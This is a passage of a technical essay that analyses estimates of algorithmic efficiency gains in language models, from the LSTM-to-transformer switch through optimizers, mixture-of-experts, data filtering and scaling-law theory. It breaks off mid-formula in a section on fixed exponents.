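Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from historical models for 2012 to 2023. They retrained small models with and without the main innovations of those years and could account for less than 10-fold. Published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested contributed another factor of less than 10, bringing the total they could explain at small scale to less than 100-fold.

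A difference in exponents could account for the rest, but estimating how much requires extrapolating two fitted lines far beyond any LSTM the MIT team trained.

### Extending the fitted lines

We can extend the lines ourselves. The MIT fits put the reducible loss at about 86.2·C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and 39.7·C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. Setting the two equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

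C_LSTM ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6)·C_transformer^1.388

so the compute-equivalent gain is about 9.4 × 10^(−6)·C_transformer^0.388. Gundlach and colleagues don't publish the figures below, which follow from their rounded fits:

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the transformer has this budget | Gain if the LSTM has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 90 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 540 | 90 |
| 10^22 | 3,200 | 340 |

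At this scale, rounding the exponent alone noticeably changes the result. With the same coefficient, the 3,200 would become about 5,000 if the LSTM's exponent were 0.0665 instead of 0.067, and about 2,100 if it were 0.0675.

The choice of which algorithm gets the budget matters even more, since it changes the gain at 10^22 FLOP almost tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues give the budget to the old algorithm in their formal definition, but their totals fit giving it to the new one. For 2023 they assume a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and find a gain of about 1,300-fold between the LSTM and their retro transformer, which has 2017-style components. The rounded fits give about 1,400-fold if the transformer has that budget and only about 230-fold if the LSTM has it.

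So the published total measures how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match a transformer trained at the 2023 frontier, not how much compute a developer with an LSTM of that size could have saved by switching.

### Rebuilding the total for 2023

The reconstruction has three parts, which Gundlach and colleagues multiply:

| Change | Gain | Orders of magnitude | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
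| LSTM to Kaplan-style transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The Kaplan-style transformer is the retro transformer with compute split between model size and data by Kaplan's rule, which rebalancing replaces with Chinchilla's. Most of the remaining 2.6-fold gain comes from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the network. Gundlach and colleagues take their estimate of up to 2-fold for these designs from other people's experiments. The later components that separate the modern transformer from the retro one add a further gain of about 1.3-fold.

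Because the three gains multiply, their shares of the total only make sense on a logarithmic scale, where they add. The first two changes account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, so Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain to scale-dependent innovations. Not all of that 88% came from growing compute, because it includes the advantage transformers already had in the smallest runs, where LSTMs were several times less efficient.

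The split between the first two rows is also less certain than their sum. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives 3.7 for rebalancing if the developer using Kaplan's rule has 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but about 7 if the developer using Chinchilla's rule has that budget, as in the rest of the calculation. Using 7 lowers the gain from the LSTM to the Kaplan-style transformer to about 190, and its share to about 64%. The total and the two rows' combined share of 88% stay the same.

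Either way, the transformer gets far more credit than it did in the study of historical models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed about 20% of the logarithmic gain to the transformer, or nearly two years of progress, but its formula allowed the transformer's advantage to change very little with scale. Much of the progress that looked like many years of small inventions could therefore have come from using one invention with more and more compute.

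The reconstructed total is about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and tokenizers, which the MIT experiments left out, could account for much of that gap. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study in which the best dataset was 10 times as efficient as a baseline, although most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. They also cite an estimate that a poor tokenizer raises training costs by 68%. A 3-fold gain from data and a 1.68-fold gain from tokenizers would together give about a 5-fold gain.

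But I don't think the reconstruction has to reach 22,000, which is a very uncertain figure that already assumes equal exponents. Even an exact match would only weakly support the changing-exponent account. If further gains from data and tokenizers did close the gap and were the same at every scale, the share of scale-dependent innovations would fall from 88% to just over 70%.

### How far the total can move

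Gundlach and colleagues tested how their estimate of total algorithmic progress depends on the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by making that gap 25% wider or narrower. When they held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they held the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

The second range is so wide because keeping the coefficient fixed makes the line pivot at 1 FLOP. The resulting lines don't match the real measurements at 10^16 FLOP, so the first range is more useful, though it still covers a factor of 74.

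A 25% change in the gap is also small in absolute terms, at about 0.0065, because the modern transformer's exponent exceeds the LSTM's by 0.026. If the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP is right but better settings would lower its loss at 10^17 FLOP by 0.04, the gap would narrow by about a quarter and the total would fall to around 500-fold. An error of 0.04 is easy to believe, given the much larger tuning effects that Porian and colleagues found. If the exponents were equal, the total would be below 20-fold.

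The share of progress from scale-dependent innovations varies less than the total. If the other innovations contribute 2.6-fold, the share is about 85% when the total is 485-fold and 91% when it is 35,860-fold. The share is therefore a more reliable estimate than the total if the exponents differ, but it can't help us decide whether they do. Refitting the lines with an irreducible loss anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the total much less than changing the exponent did.

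Epoch AI's more basic objection is that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP for transformers and 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions reach 10^23. In its survey, Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and points out that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale. I think the problem is worse for the LSTM. To match a retro transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiment.

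When the curves are extrapolated this far, their shape matters as much as their slope. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fits give the retro transformer a total loss of about 2.7. The measured losses are also roughly compatible with an LSTM that levels off at 2.8. That LSTM could never match the transformer, so no total efficiency gain could be calculated. The MIT team's own fits have the LSTM levelling off near 1.9, but the evidence for that is limited.

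Some evidence from compute budgets between those of the experiment and the 2023 frontier suggests a smaller gain. The smaller transformer of 2017 took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, and at that budget the fits imply that the retro transformer is about 90 times as efficient as an LSTM. In Hernandez and Brown's two translation comparisons, the advantage was only 61-fold and 9-fold. This is a loose check, because translation is a different task and the stronger LSTM system had years of engineering behind it, but that system trailed by much less than the fits imply.

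### Why several totals are in circulation

The reconstructed total has changed with the version of the paper and with the year at which the calculation ends:

| Total gain | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 2012–2023, trend in historical models | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| 21,400 | 2017–2025, first version of the reconstruction | Forethought, and Epoch AI as "over 20,000" |
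| 6,930 | 2012–2023, first version | Conference abstract of Gundlach and colleagues |
| 3,360 | 2012–2023, revised version of November 2026 | Gundlach and colleagues |

The close match between 21,400 and 22,000 is a coincidence. The first figure runs to 2025, when the largest training runs used far more compute than in 2023, and the gain grows with compute. For 2023, the same version of the paper gave a 6,930-fold gain, less than a third of the historical estimate.

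The revision then halved the 6,930-fold estimate. The contribution of scale-dependent innovations fell from about 2,700-fold to about 1,300-fold, while that of the other innovations stayed at about 2.6-fold. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still has the older number, with scale-dependent innovations responsible for close to 90% of the logarithmic gain.

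A small change in the LSTM's exponent can produce a revision of that size. If the LSTM's loss at 10^17 FLOP stays the same, lowering its exponent from 0.067 to 0.0645 doubles the total. Extending the revised total to 2025, with compute growing 4.2-fold a year, gives a gain of about 8,600-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Arguments that rely on a gain of 20,000-fold or more therefore need a smaller number, though the direction of the effect is the same.

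*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published a month before the revision, uses the figures of 6,930 and 2,700 to estimate the scale-independent gain, meaning the gain from innovations that help equally at every scale, at about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9% a year. The revision does not change this result. But the estimate leaves out the gain from switching to the transformer, which a developer whose compute never grew would also have received, by whatever factor applied at that budget.

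### Progress at a fixed budget

To estimate that developer's progress, we have to choose one fixed compute budget. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at roughly 20-fold. The rounded fits approximately agree. Multiplying the LSTM-to-transformer gain by the other 2.6-fold gain gives about 19-fold if the LSTM has the 10^16 FLOP and about 36-fold if the transformer has it. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given 32-fold over a decade and about 45-fold over the full eleven years from 2012 to 2023, which is more than any of these estimates.

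At 10^18 FLOP, the first version of the paper implied a 155-fold gain, and the revised fits give about 160-fold if that is the transformer's compute budget. The estimate changed little because 10^18 FLOP is only slightly beyond the measured range, and for the same reason it deserves more confidence than the 2023 total.

Forethought used the exponent gap to separate progress at constant compute from progress along the growing frontier. A 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 means that efficiency doubled about every 7 months, close to the historical estimate of 8 months. A 155-fold gain over the same period means that it doubled about every 13 months. Extending the revised total to 2025 would make the first doubling time about 7.3 months, still much shorter than the second.

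Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling about every 18 months. The doubling time is 18 months rather than 13 only because the gain is spread over more years. Nearly all of the gain came from a single switch that became possible in 2017, so both rates make one large jump look like steady improvement.

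Yearly rates do allow a comparison with hardware. The relevant measure is how many operations a dollar buys, because growth in total training compute also includes bigger budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, this doubled every 2.1 years for the graphics chips used in machine learning. Carried over eleven years, that is about 38-fold:

| 2012–2023 | Total gain | Gain per year | Doubling time |
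|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, at 10^16 FLOP | 20 | 1.3 | 31 months |
| Chips, operations per dollar | 38 | 1.4 | 25 months |
| Algorithms, at 10^18 FLOP | 155 | 1.6 | 18 months |
| Algorithms, along the frontier to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360 | 2.1 | 11 months |

So whether software or hardware improved faster in those years depends on the size of the training run. Cheaper chips helped more than better algorithms for people training very small models, while algorithms helped far more at the frontier, but only because spending on compute had also grown. Chips have recently improved faster than their long-run trend. Epoch AI estimates that the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of AI chips grew about 49% a year from early 2023 to late 2025.

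The same table gives a better idea of how much of the 2023 total depended on larger compute budgets. About 1.3 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude were available at 10^16 FLOP, so just over 60% of the total came only with more compute. With 10^18 FLOP as the starting point, that share is a little under 40%. Both shares are well below the 88% attributed to scale-dependent innovations.

### Checking the fixed-budget rate

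Two other experiments give almost the same yearly rate as the 10^18 FLOP estimate. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. The data also stay the same, so the record shows how much better training methods help at one small scale. Gundlach estimates that the compute needed fell about 30-fold, or 1.61-fold a year when spread over 2019 to 2026.

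Patel and Han compared the complete 2019 recipe and dataset directly with those of 2025 and measured algorithmic progress of 1.57-fold a year (interval 1.49 to 1.65), or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains for models and data gives a much higher estimate of 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, so the direct comparison is the safer summary of their experiment.

The three rates of 1.58, 1.61 and 1.57 don't strongly confirm each other, because they cover different things. The first mostly reflects the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The other two start with a transformer. The speedrun keeps the data fixed, while Patel and Han include better data, without which their rate is only 1.24-fold a year.

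The estimates no longer agree over the years they both cover, 2019 to 2023. The MIT reconstruction gives a gain of only 2.85-fold at this scale, or about 1.3-fold a year, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that the speedrun exaggerates progress, because contestants tune their methods to one benchmark and some of the tricks won't work in larger models, but also thinks that the reconstruction probably misses some innovations. The contestants set their records from 2024 onwards, so averaging the gain back to 2019 is weak evidence of when it happened. Patel and Han's model-only rate is the closest match to the reconstruction, and together they suggest that small transformers improved slowly, excluding gains from data.

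Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why fixed-compute research might achieve faster progress than these rates suggest. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because their compute was growing. If budgets had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. The measured 155-fold gain for small runs came from research largely aimed at bigger ones, so it could understate what researchers would have found if they had been limited to small runs.

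### The rate depends on the reference algorithm

The size of an efficiency gain depends on both the compute budget and the older algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers. The design stays the same, but each model gets more compute than the last, in line with the growth of frontier training runs.

The efficiency of this series relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Relative to dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, it stays at 2-fold because the developers never improve their methods. If the reference is a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule, the growth rate varies with scale. The rounded fits give a similar result for the LSTM comparison. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the gain over an LSTM rises by about 60% a year for the retro transformer and 75% for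 the modern one.

The estimate of past progress also depends on the choice of reference. Progress by 2023 is 3,360-fold relative to an LSTM, but only about 10-fold relative to a Kaplan-style transformer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (3.7-fold from rebalancing times 2.6-fold from other innovations). Over the six years after the transformer appeared, a 10-fold gain is roughly 1.5-fold a year, not counting better data and tokenizers.

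## Do other improvements also gain more at larger scale?

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Developers also adopted many smaller inventions, and the gains from some of them do not grow this way. Researchers have measured several of these inventions at only one compute budget, so the grouping below is rough.

| Improvement | Gain | As compute grows |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 | Probably constant |
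| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 | Probably constant |
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87 | Probably constant |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 | Constant over a short range |
| Muon instead of AdamW | 1.1 to 2.1 | Disputed |
| Chinchilla's split of compute instead of Kaplan's | 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 | Grows |
| Mixture-of-experts instead of dense models | 4.6 or 20 at 10^20 FLOP | Grows |
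| Filtering web text | Above 1 at today's budgets | Fades |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | No reliable curve | Probably grows |

### Small changes to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues measured the first four gains by changing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A full run took only about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Two other changes made little difference, as RMSNorm was 1.09 times as efficient as ordinary layer normalization and three learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%. Other published estimates of the gain from rotary encoding range from 1.1 to 1.7, and Gundlach and colleagues expect this gain to depend on the length of the training passages.

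The team did not test each component separately at several compute budgets. The evidence for constant gains is that the modern and retro transformers, which differ in four components, have nearly equal exponents. A growing gain from one component could in principle cancel a shrinking gain from another, but these gains are so small that there isn't much to cancel. The team did run SGD at several sizes and found almost the same slope as with AdamW.

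A compute ratio between two successful runs also misses some of the value of these components. The MIT team found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer with SGD using batches of more than 128 passages. Patel and Han argue that much model research helped mainly by making larger compute budgets usable, because gradients explode or memory runs out as models grow. Better normalization might therefore save a modest amount of compute in a small model but prevent a large one from failing, a difference that a constant multiplier can't describe.

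### Gains that don't multiply with each other

If the gains from the separate components multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro transformer and 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. The measured gains were 1.33 times and 7.9 times.

Gundlach and colleagues explain this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine in a modern car might perform far worse than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested every old part this way would overestimate how much each modern part had contributed. Similarly, Adam helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

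The two shortfalls are the same one. The predicted gain from switching from the LSTM to the retro transformer is 6.1 (21.7 divided by 3.55), and the measured gain is 5.9 (7.9 divided by 1.33). The gain from that switch therefore multiplies almost exactly with the gain from the later changes, so nearly all the shortfall comes from interactions among the transformer's own components.

Much of the shortfall may also come from mixing two methods. The MIT team measured the separate components from individual training curves but took the combined gain of 1.33 from fitted scaling lines. When measured from individual curves, the combined gain is 2.7, about three quarters of the predicted 3.55, so some interaction remains.

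Either way, a forecaster who multiplies published gains will probably overestimate progress. The 2026 blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the transformer itself, have brought less than a 10-fold gain. That guess includes about 3-fold for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold for the small components and 2-fold for tricks that the MIT team didn't study. A commenter listed more than a dozen such tricks from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models. One of the MIT paper's authors replied that the paper stops in mid-2023 and deliberately leaves out later inventions.

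According to the post, the 1.68-fold gain for tokenizers is also doubtful because it comes from using an English-only tokenizer on multilingual text, which few developers would do. A recent tokenizer compressed text only 0–15% better than GPT-2's, depending on the type of text.

### Does Muon's advantage last?

An optimizer determines how a model's parameters change after each batch of text. AdamW scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the strength of the update across the matrix's directions.

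The best evidence for a constant gain comes from *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), which fits a frontier for each optimizer. The exponents are all about 0.05, and AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss (interval 1.49 to 1.63), so Muon uses about 35% less. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needs 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP and that its advantage grows slightly with model size.

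Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the speedup over AdamW from Muon and similar optimizers fell from 1.4x in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x in models with 1.2 billion. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers and tuned all eleven carefully. They attribute many of the larger speedups reported elsewhere to weak baselines. In a widely used recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup claimed for many new optimizers.

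If the smallest and largest models in that comparison were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, the largest used about 85 times as much compute. In that case, the gain shrank by about 12% with every tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate it would disappear after roughly another sixfold increase. But Wen and colleagues extrapolated the optimizer settings for their largest models from smaller ones, so tuning error could explain part of the decline.

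Evidence from larger runs is inconclusive. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on benchmarks in runs of about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so its gain at ordinary batch sizes may be small or zero. Muon's results kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW's did not. This difference matters in large runs, where developers use big batches to keep many chips busy.

Two papers report steeper slopes for Muon, but neither compares it with AdamW in language models of different sizes. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) uses SGD as the baseline and varies only the amount of data for a model with about 100 million parameters. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) uses a toy model in which only the last layer learns. Its exponent in model size was 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon and 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW. Ramani and Jain leave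 open whether the difference would carry over to large language models.

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), small language models trained with Muon did better than those trained with AdamW given equal data but worse given equal time, because Muon's calculations took up over half the training time in the standard implementation. Wen and colleagues put the extra computation at under 10% with a good implementation. I think a modest gain that stays constant or slowly fades with scale fits these results better than one that grows.

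### Why a wrong split costs more at larger budgets

Kaplan's rule for dividing compute put too much into model size and too little into data. Later researchers traced the error to small models, the exclusion of embedding parameters and a warmup of constant length. We can calculate its cost from Hoffmann and colleagues' law, with N parameters and D training tokens:

L − 1.69 = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

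The best split increases N as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Gundlach and colleagues write Kaplan's rule as

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6)·C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4·C^0.27

The model's size relative to the best size therefore grows as C^0.28. Once it is too large, every tenfold increase in compute makes it another 1.9 times too large and its dataset another 1.9 times too small. Putting Kaplan's N and D into the law gives a reducible loss of

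R(C) = 28,738·C^(−0.248) + 20.3·C^(−0.0756)

A well-balanced run reaches a reducible loss of R with about 5.4 × 10^19/R^6.5 FLOP. Dividing C by that amount gives the gain from correcting the split:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20)·C·R(C)^6.51

| Budget under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Model size relative to the best size | Gain from correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.17 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
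| 10^22 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 29 | 18 |
| 10^26 | 104 | 130 |

The two rules agree at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Small errors in model size in either direction matter little because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, but the penalty rises quickly once the model is several times too large.

The gain rises in both directions, as it did with the invented rule in the second section, so the correction isn't a simple change of exponent. Kaplan's curve is the sum of two power laws, so its slope changes gradually, from about 0.15 at 10^19 FLOP to 0.09 at 10^25. The gain approaches a power law, with an exponent of 0.51, only at enormous budgets, where lack of data accounts for almost all the reducible loss. The MIT paper offers that power law as an approximation from roughly 10^23 FLOP, but at that budget it gives a gain of only 3, compared with 7.3 from the full formula.

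The formula probably exaggerates what developers gained. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. With that much compute, Kaplan's rule in this form would have given it about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By the same loss formula, correcting Kaplan's split would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 11, but correcting GPT-3's actual split would have reduced it by only a factor of 3. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers followed.

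### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces each feedforward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Two scaling studies found that the gain from MoE grows with compute and exceeds the 2-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

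In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) trained over 100 models, varying the expert size, model size and amount of data. They estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP.

An advantage that doubles over five orders of magnitude of compute grows only about 15% for every tenfold increase. The MIT fits imply that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows 2.4-fold for the same increase. Krajewski and colleagues' fitted exponents for model size and data give nearly equal compute exponents, about 0.065 for MoE and 0.063 for dense models, so most of the MoE gain comes from a better coefficient and is already present at small scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*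 (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result, identifying when extra experts mainly change constants rather than exponents.

The estimate at 10^25 FLOP is much less certain than the one at 10^20, because none of the MoE runs could have used much more than 10^20 FLOP, given the sizes and training lengths in the paper. The fit also puts the irreducible loss at 0.47 and predicts a total loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both are below the usual estimates of irreducible loss for similar text, so the predicted loss may be lower than any model can reach.

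Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at Ant Group and found smaller gains that grow faster with compute. With 3.1% of the experts active and the best expert size, their formula gives a gain of about 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^22. The gain grows by about 26% with every tenfold increase in compute.

A larger experiment then tested the prediction by comparing an MoE model that stored 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion for each token with a dense model that had 6.1 billion. After a trillion tokens of the same data, the two models' losses differed by about 0.01, and the MoE model scored slightly higher on average across benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0). The MoE model used about a seventh of the compute, but storing its parameters took nearly three times the memory, which FLOP counts don't measure.

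The two studies' estimates still differ by a factor of four at 10^20 FLOP. Tian and colleagues point to differences in tuning, in the definition of expert size and in the share of experts active. That share was 1 in 64 in the earlier study and about 1 in 32 in theirs, but their formula implies that halving it raises the gain only from 4.6 to 5.5. Tuning more likely explains the rest, because Tian and colleagues chose settings for each compute budget, while the earlier team used the same settings throughout.

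An earlier study predicted that dense models would overtake MoE models beyond about a trillion parameters, but it trained models of every size on 130 billion tokens. MoE models need more data to do well, so the largest ones trained on far too little. An improvement can therefore appear to grow or fade with scale depending on what else experimenters scale along with the model.

A gain of 7 instead of 2 would raise the MIT team's total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the share from scale-dependent improvements from 88% to about 97%. A gain of 7 would be too high for 2012 to 2023, because the better ways of scaling experts mostly came later. A calculation for 2025 or 2026 should include them.

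### When filtering stops helping

Developers usually remove most of the text they collect from the web before training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested what happens without this step. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst loss of the six datasets at small training budgets and the best at large ones.

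Filtering raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. A developer with plenty of compute has to repeat the same documents many times, and the model learns less each time. Bad text also does less harm to large models than to small ones. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, and a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled documents, while a model with 15 million parameters did worse.

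The crossing point depends on how much text is available as well as on compute. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text filtered with RefinedWeb, a common filter, after about one pass through a collection of 670 million tokens, three passes through one of 2 billion, and ten passes through one of 10 billion. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict a crossing near 10^30 FLOP. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so filtering should still help at today's budgets.

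The prediction extrapolates the size of the collection by a factor of 24,000, so the crossing could be far from 10^30 FLOP. It also covers only one filter, and a better one might stay useful at larger scales. The direction of the trend seems more reliable, because the advantage of filtering shrank consistently as the models grew.

### Data gains measured with benchmarks

At 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han found a larger gain from better data (12.0) than from better model recipes (3.7). The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, an open model. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a set of web text that a trained classifier selected as useful.

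These gains are in benchmark scores, not loss. Patel and Han couldn't fairly compare losses on one fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. A dataset of educational pages may help a model answer quiz questions without much improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. Mohri and colleagues cite a study in which quality filtering improved benchmark results but not the loss on high-quality text. We therefore can't simply include the 12-fold gain in the MIT team's total, which is based on loss.

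Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. If scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, effects that add in score would multiply in compute. But multiplying the recipe and dataset gains gives 44, about three times the gain from directly comparing the 2019 and 2025 combinations. The recipes and datasets may interact, or the relationship may not be linear. Noise in the benchmarks could also explain some of the difference.

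The 12-fold gain also applies to only one budget, and Patel and Han expect it to shrink because larger models can learn from more mediocre text. Frontier developers also have reason to filter less because they train models on up to 100 times more data than is compute-optimal, and strict filtering would force them to repeat the same text dozens of times.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models use more computation per answer. We can't tell from a single estimate whether the gain grows with scale.

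Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably does gain more at larger scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce anything. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the model solves the problem at least once in 81% of cases. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to less than 2%, and almost all the computation is wasted. Forethought also cites findings that small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger ones.

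These findings suggest a threshold, but they don't show how the gain changes above it. A model that already solves most of its training problems has little left to learn from them, so the gain could level off unless developers supply harder ones. Forethought knows of no study that cleanly plots the gain against FLOP. Such a study would be hard to design because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that also affect the result. Reinforcement learning may also be most valuable for tasks unlike those used in training, and Forethought knows of no accepted way to measure that.

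## Can architecture change the exponent, or do the data and the training method fix it?

Knowing why loss follows a power law would help us judge whether a gain will keep growing with compute. Some theories trace the exponent to the statistics of text, others to the way networks learn. A set of experiments from September 2026 found architectures with slightly higher exponents, although both kinds of theory can support the argument that a better architecture changes only the coefficient.

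### Power laws in the data

The older explanation starts from the fact that text contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* summarises the version by Michaud and colleagues, in which a model has to learn many separate tasks whose importance follows a power law. If the model learns the most important tasks first, its loss also falls as a power law. For simpler, linear models, Bahri and colleagues derived power laws in loss from power laws in the data.

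Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, sets out the basic calculation. Suppose pattern number j adds j^(−b) to the loss until the model learns it, and a model with resources R has learned the first R^ρ patterns. The patterns it hasn't learned then add up to a loss proportional to

R^(−ρ(b−1))

With b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the exponent is 0.15. The data determine b, but ρ depends on the learner. An architecture that learns every pattern with half the resources changes only the coefficient. One that is especially good at learning rare patterns could raise ρ to, say, 0.3 and the exponent to 0.18. So even if the power law comes from the data, the architecture may affect its exponent. In other theories, the exponent depends only on the structure of the data, so the architecture cannot change it.

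The loss can follow a power law even if the data don't contain one, though. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes small transformers that learned to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points. The network has no power laws in it, but the transformers' loss still followed one. The same team then trained transformers on increasingly realistic text. The exponent for model size was 0.98 on text generated from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs, 0.55 on text from a one-layer transformer and 0.50 on text from a two-layer one, while the exponent for the amount of data stayed around 0.5. So the data can evidently influence the exponent for model size.

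The training method may also affect the exponent. On real text, the model-size exponent was about 0.35 with the standard way of setting initial weights and learning rates, and about 0.5 with a method that adjusts them to the network's width. But this is only weak evidence, because the two sets of runs also used different passage lengths and batch sizes.

### A translator with an LSTM inside

The best-known evidence that architecture leaves the exponent alone comes from translation. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German translators on up to 512 million sentence pairs. They compared three designs with about 300 million parameters each. One used a transformer to read the English sentence and another to write the German one. The second used a single transformer for both jobs, and the third replaced the German-writing transformer with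 an LSTM. They fitted each design with

L = a·(1/D + c)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions and c reflects the model's limited capacity. While data are scarce, loss falls as D^(−p). A shared exponent of 0.285 fitted all three designs well.

According to the fitted coefficients, when data are scarce, the LSTM version needs only about 8% more data than the version with two transformers to reach any given loss. The multiplicative model predicts this constant ratio, and Hestness and colleagues had found the same pattern among recurrent networks.

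But this experiment is a weak test of LSTMs. A transformer still encoded the English sentence, and the sentence pairs averaged only about 54 tokens, so the LSTM rarely had to retain information for long. The experiment also measured scaling with data, not compute. Bansal and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for very different architectures.

The one change that lowered the exponent was replacing the English sentences in the data with machine translations of the German ones, which reduced it to about 0.19. Filtering the sentence pairs or adding random errors left it between 0.28 and 0.30. Using a larger model to produce the translations improved the coefficients but not the exponent.

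### Three errors and a one-sixth law

In June 2026, Liu and Gore made a more ambitious case for fixed exponents. They propose that current language models form a "universality class", a term from physics for systems that differ in their details but share the same exponents. Their formula adds three sources of error to the irreducible loss:

L = L_0 + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

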